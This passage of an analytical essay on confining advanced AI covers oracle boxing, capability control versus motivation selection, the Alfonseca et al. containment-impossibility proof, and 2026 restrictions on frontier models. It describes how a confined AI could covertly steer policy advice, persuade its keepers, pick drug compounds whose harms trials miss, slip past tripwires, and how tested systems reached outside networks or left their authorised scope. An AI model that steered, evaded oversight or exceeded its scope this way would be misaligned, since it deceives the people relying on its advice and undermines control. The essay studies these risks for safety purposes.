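"Strictly safer" also has to be a comparison of the same system in the same hands, with and without a box. People may take more risks if they trust the box. If confinement cut the small risk from each system by three quarters, but that trust led developers to run five systems instead of one, the total risk would rise by about a quarter.

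A system with good aims may be less safe in a box than outside it. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky is uneasy about people using human judgement to direct powers that no human could have invented. A fully trustworthy AI that acted in the world would manage the consequences itself. If it ran the voucher scheme, it could notice in the second year that small publishers were selling their businesses, and change the rules. In a box, it would have to wait for somebody to ask. This is a real disadvantage of confinement, but developers can be sure it applies to their system only if they already know that the system's aims are good.

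Armstrong doesn't consider an oracle safe. Its operators could still fall for its arguments, depend on it too much, or adopt brilliant technology that contains hidden flaws, which he calls "poison pills". He writes that good intentions are no defence, because the system could offer a generous person a world without poverty or disease in return for more power. He would always use physical confinement but never rely on it alone. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), he, Sandberg and Bostrom had written only that an oracle "might be safer" than an unrestricted AI.

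### Safety and usefulness depend on the same output

A confined system influences the world through the same output that makes it useful. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered an extreme form of confinement, an AI inside a simulated world from which nothing can leak out. He judged it "impossible, or at least pointless", because an AI must have some effect on people to be of any use or interest, and information leaves the simulation as soon as they observe it. He still thought an imperfect version could help with early systems, because people could study them before deciding how much access to allow.

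Chalmers added that people would have to stop information from leaking in as well, since a system that understands human psychology can work out what will persuade its keepers. For advice about society, this would make the system as useless as closing the output would. Keeping it ignorant of newspapers and voters would prevent it from steering them, but also from telling a minister which press scheme will work. A partial limit on what the system learns is hard to judge because, as Armstrong points out, a highly capable system could infer a great deal from any question, and operators cannot measure how much they are giving away.

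In *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines that researchers seal a superintelligence in a cave, cut it off from the Internet and let only trained security experts speak to it. He calls such a system "possibly safe but definitely useless". If the experts ask it for a cancer cure and people use the answer, they will mass-produce a chemical the system designed and inject it into millions of patients. The system would then affect those patients without leaving the cave.

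A cure designed by a confined system could still be useful, because people can test it before giving it to everyone. Chemists could make a small amount and doctors could run a trial. Even if none of 3,000 patients suffered a particular serious harm, the drug might still cause up to about 1,000 cases among a million patients, and the trial would miss any harm that takes ten years to appear. Society accepts the same risks from drugs designed by people. But a misaligned system, unlike a drug company, might look for compounds whose harms a trial would miss.

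How much a restriction improves safety depends on what the operators give up. If they consult the steering adviser in the selection model half as often, they avoid half the steering but also lose half the benefit of its advice. They can do better by choosing which questions to drop. Suppose 80 of the hundred questions concern devices and 20 concern policies, and that the hidden effects of devices are a tenth as large as those of policies. The total expected hidden effect is about 33 units, and 23 of those come from the policies. If every question is equally useful, dropping the policy questions removes about 70 percent of the steering and a fifth of the benefit.

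This trade-off works very well for a company that mainly wants pumps and batteries, but a government that built the system for advice on pensions and the press would lose most of what it wanted.

### Limiting what a system can do and shaping what it wants

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes two approaches to controlling an advanced AI. Capability control limits what the system can do, and motivation selection shapes its goals. A summary of the book, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, lists boxing as one of four methods of capability control. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) describes the other three as making the system depend on rewards that people control, running it on inferior hardware or data (stunting), and setting tripwires that shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous.

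These other methods do little about a steered memo. A system that depends on people's rewards has a reason to please them. Stunting would probably weaken the steering, but it would also make the advice worse. A tripwire is triggered by something alarming, and a recommendation to introduce newspaper vouchers looks ordinary.

Motivation selection includes programming ethical principles into the system, giving it a procedure for choosing better ones, and adding AI to something already benign, such as a human brain. It also includes teaching the system to behave within certain limits, which Bostrom calls domesticity. An adviser that had really learned to want only to give a good answer would not deliberately steer anyone, whether or not it was confined.

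Bostrom treats capability control as a supplement to shaping a system's aims, mainly because restrictions gain time without making the system trustworthy. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on this part of the book, compares capability control to slowing down AI research, in that it helps in the short term while people look for something better but doesn't let them safely use a superintelligence to its full capacity. Yampolskiy (2020) says in *On Controllability of AI* that such methods are generally agreed to be "at best temporary safety measures".

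In the boxed-AI scenario, the physical confinement never fails. It is still only a temporary measure, because the operators will eventually want advice they cannot check, and confining the system does not help them judge whether to trust that advice.

Armstrong also expects work on an AI's motivation to help more than better confinement. He argues that people already have a good idea of how to confine a machine, while even partial progress on its motivation would make a confined oracle safer. The easiest way to teach a system an aim is through feedback, which developers can use even for concepts they cannot define. But it is then hard to inspect what the system has learned, and developers cannot be sure how it has understood those concepts. An explicit formula for its aims would be easier to check, though much harder to write. Training with feedback also gives the system practice in influencing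 the people who reward it.

One of his more specific suggestions is to make the system discount the future heavily. If it discounted by 10 percent a month, an outcome five years away would count for about 1/550 as much as the same outcome today, so the system would have very little reason to recommend vouchers in order to concentrate ownership five years later. Developers might also make an oracle indifferent to how its answers affect people. It would then have no reason to steer anyone, but, like a tool without goals, it would also have no reason to warn anyone. Neither suggestion prevents accidental side effects, and both assume that developers can give a system exactly the aims they choose.

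### Has mathematics ruled out containment?

Alfonseca and colleagues make a stronger claim than Armstrong or Bostrom. They argue that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle because of the limits of computation.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" describes a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives the state of the world as an input D and can act on the world according to the result. The harming problem is to decide whether running R on D will harm people. A program Harm(R, D) that solved it would have to give the right answer in finite time for every R and D. A second program, Control(R, D), would let R run if Harm returned "no" and stop it if Harm returned "yes".

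The proof uses the halting problem, the task of telling whether a program will eventually stop, which Wentworth gave as an example of something that no general method can do. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a solution to the harming problem would provide one:

1. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then carries out an instruction that harms people.
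2. T runs in isolation, so it harms nobody. The new program therefore harms people if T stops, and never reaches the harmful instruction if T runs forever.
3. If Harm existed, it could examine the new program and report whether it harms people. That would reveal whether T stops.
4. No procedure can do this for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist.

They then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and that the state of the world could contain any input. They conclude that no program can solve the containment problem.

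The proof rules out a checker that is right about every program, but people may still be able to judge a particular program correctly. Yampolskiy, who argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, accepts that they can verify a simple tic-tac-toe program from its source code and control it completely.

Alfonseca and colleagues' own paper gives another example, the busy beaver. Among very simple programs of a given size, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols before stopping. No general method can identify busy beavers, but individual cases can be settled. When the paper appeared, nobody knew whether the best known program with five internal states, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, was a busy beaver, because nobody had proved that about 40 other candidates run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration confirmed that it was, using a computer-checked proof.

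Their definition of containment also requires more than safety. The control strategy must stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and let it act in all other cases. A program that never lets the machine act would be easy to write and would prevent all the harm the machine could do, but it would not meet this definition. A more useful checker could approve only the programs it can prove harmless. It would refuse some harmless programs but never approve a harmful one. The theorem rules out only a checker that approves every harmless program and refuses every harmful one, so it is a result about the trade-off between safety and usefulness.

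A time limit also changes the problem, because running a program in isolation for an hour shows whether it stops within an hour. The proof also assumes that the machine has an instruction that harms people. But a confined system can only produce text, and whether the text does harm depends on what the operators do with it. Studying the program alone therefore cannot show whether it will cause harm, even if the program is simple.

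Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate some of these replies. They acknowledge that engineers can formally verify restricted kinds of program, such as those for train scheduling. But they think a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty must take the state of the world as input and cannot work under such restrictions. The comparison with tic-tac-toe does not remove this serious practical difficulty. They also concede that people are reasonably confident in billions of programs they run without proof of safety, but write that computability theory cannot determine whether the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

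The theorem assumes the best case, that somebody has already defined harm precisely. The operators in the newspaper case would struggle long before the halting problem became an obstacle, because they would first have to agree on whether having fewer newspaper owners is a harm.

### Confinement in 2026

The leading AI systems are used far more openly than the sealed adviser. More than a billion people use them each week, and many can search the web, run programs or work in a user's accounts. Even a chatbot without these tools fits the scenario poorly, because its developer runs many copies of it and no single group of operators decides what to do with the answers.

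Developers restrict their most capable models. In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying users. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full abilities in computer security. Business Today reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon later that month, also with restricted access at first. Measures like these limit who can use a model or what it will help with, but they don't confine it, because approved users may still connect it to other software.

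OpenAI came closer to confinement in late September. According to the Press Trust of India, AI systems under test had reached outside networks in 2026, and the company said it would pause other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools, broadly defined. A model that can answer questions but not use tools is close to an oracle. But OpenAI presented the restriction as a pause and did not propose making it permanent.

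The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. A few days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts also resemble the scenario in that the public received documents from a system it could not use. Mathematicians could not question the model about its results, whereas the operators in the scenario can ask follow-up questions.

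### Why people open boxes by choice

Armstrong's paper is mostly about whether people could keep a system in its box if they wanted to, but they may not want to. Suppose two retailers use equally capable systems to set prices. One lets its system change prices directly every hour, while the other has a manager who approves each change and gets through one a day. The first retailer can then try 24 changes for every one the second tries. If these changes bring in even a little money, the second retailer has a reason to let its own system change prices directly. The manager might begin by approving changes in batches, then check only the large ones, and eventually stop checking, without the system having to persuade anyone.

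A box also protects the world only from the system inside it. Alexander imagines that twenty responsible teams keep their superintelligences in caves and a twenty-first is a little less responsible. He points out that only about ten years after IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, equally strong chess programs ran on ordinary laptops. Similarly, according to the notes in *Superintelligence 13*, an unconstrained AI will overtake the confined one as soon as somebody else is less careful.

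If each of the 21 teams independently had a 95 percent chance of keeping its system confined, the chance that all of them would succeed would be only 34 percent. Raising that to 90 percent would require a 99.5 percent chance for each team. Real teams would not be independent, however, because once one of them opened its box and began to profit, the others would be under more pressure to follow. A common rule with effective enforcement would reduce that pressure on all of them.

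Competition therefore makes companies likely, but not certain, to loosen confinement. OpenAI has strong rivals and still restricted its own models, at least for a time. Confinement also limits usefulness more for some work than for other work. A mathematician who wants a proof may lose little if the system cannot act on the world, while the retailer loses most of what the system could do. Confinement will probably last longest where people mainly want documents, as in much scientific work and some advice to governments.

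### Is the scenario a distraction?

If people usually choose to let AI systems out of confinement, a scenario in which one stays confined for decades may seem a waste of attention. Systems that act directly are already common. Criminals can misuse them, and companies or governments can use them to gain power over everyone else. A research group that spent its whole budget on better confinement would do little to prevent either.

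The objection is right about what to expect and about bunkers, but it is less convincing about advice. A connected system has more ways to affect the world, and it can still do so through recommendations, many of which its users cannot check.

*Superintelligence FAQ* describes how Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, posted the currency's design to a cryptography forum. So many people adopted it that Nakamoto, who had kept a store of the coins, became a multibillionaire. Alexander uses the case to suggest how much a superintelligent programmer could do with Internet access, but it also illustrates the power of text alone. On his account, Nakamoto needed only one post, and Bitcoin spread because readers liked the design and used it. A confined system couldn't have owned the coins, but its operators could have published a similar design on its behalf.

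Open systems also differ from the sealed adviser. Steering is harder because users can compare rival systems and no single group of operators controls a whole country's decisions. It is easier because a popular model advises far more people than the sealed adviser would, and any leaning it has can enter every conversation. In the units of the selection model, suppose a million managers and officials each follow one recommendation, and a slight leaning gives each recommendation an average hidden effect of only 0.01. The total effect would be 10,000, ten times the standard deviation of 1,000 expected from chance, even though the leaning would be too small to notice in any one conversation. Each of these decisions would, however, matter much less than a national press law.

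A good test of research inspired by the scenario is whether it would still be useful if the system were not confined. Methods for finding a pattern across thousands of recommendations would still help, as would paying media economists who can judge a press reform without asking the system, but a thicker wall around the server room would not.
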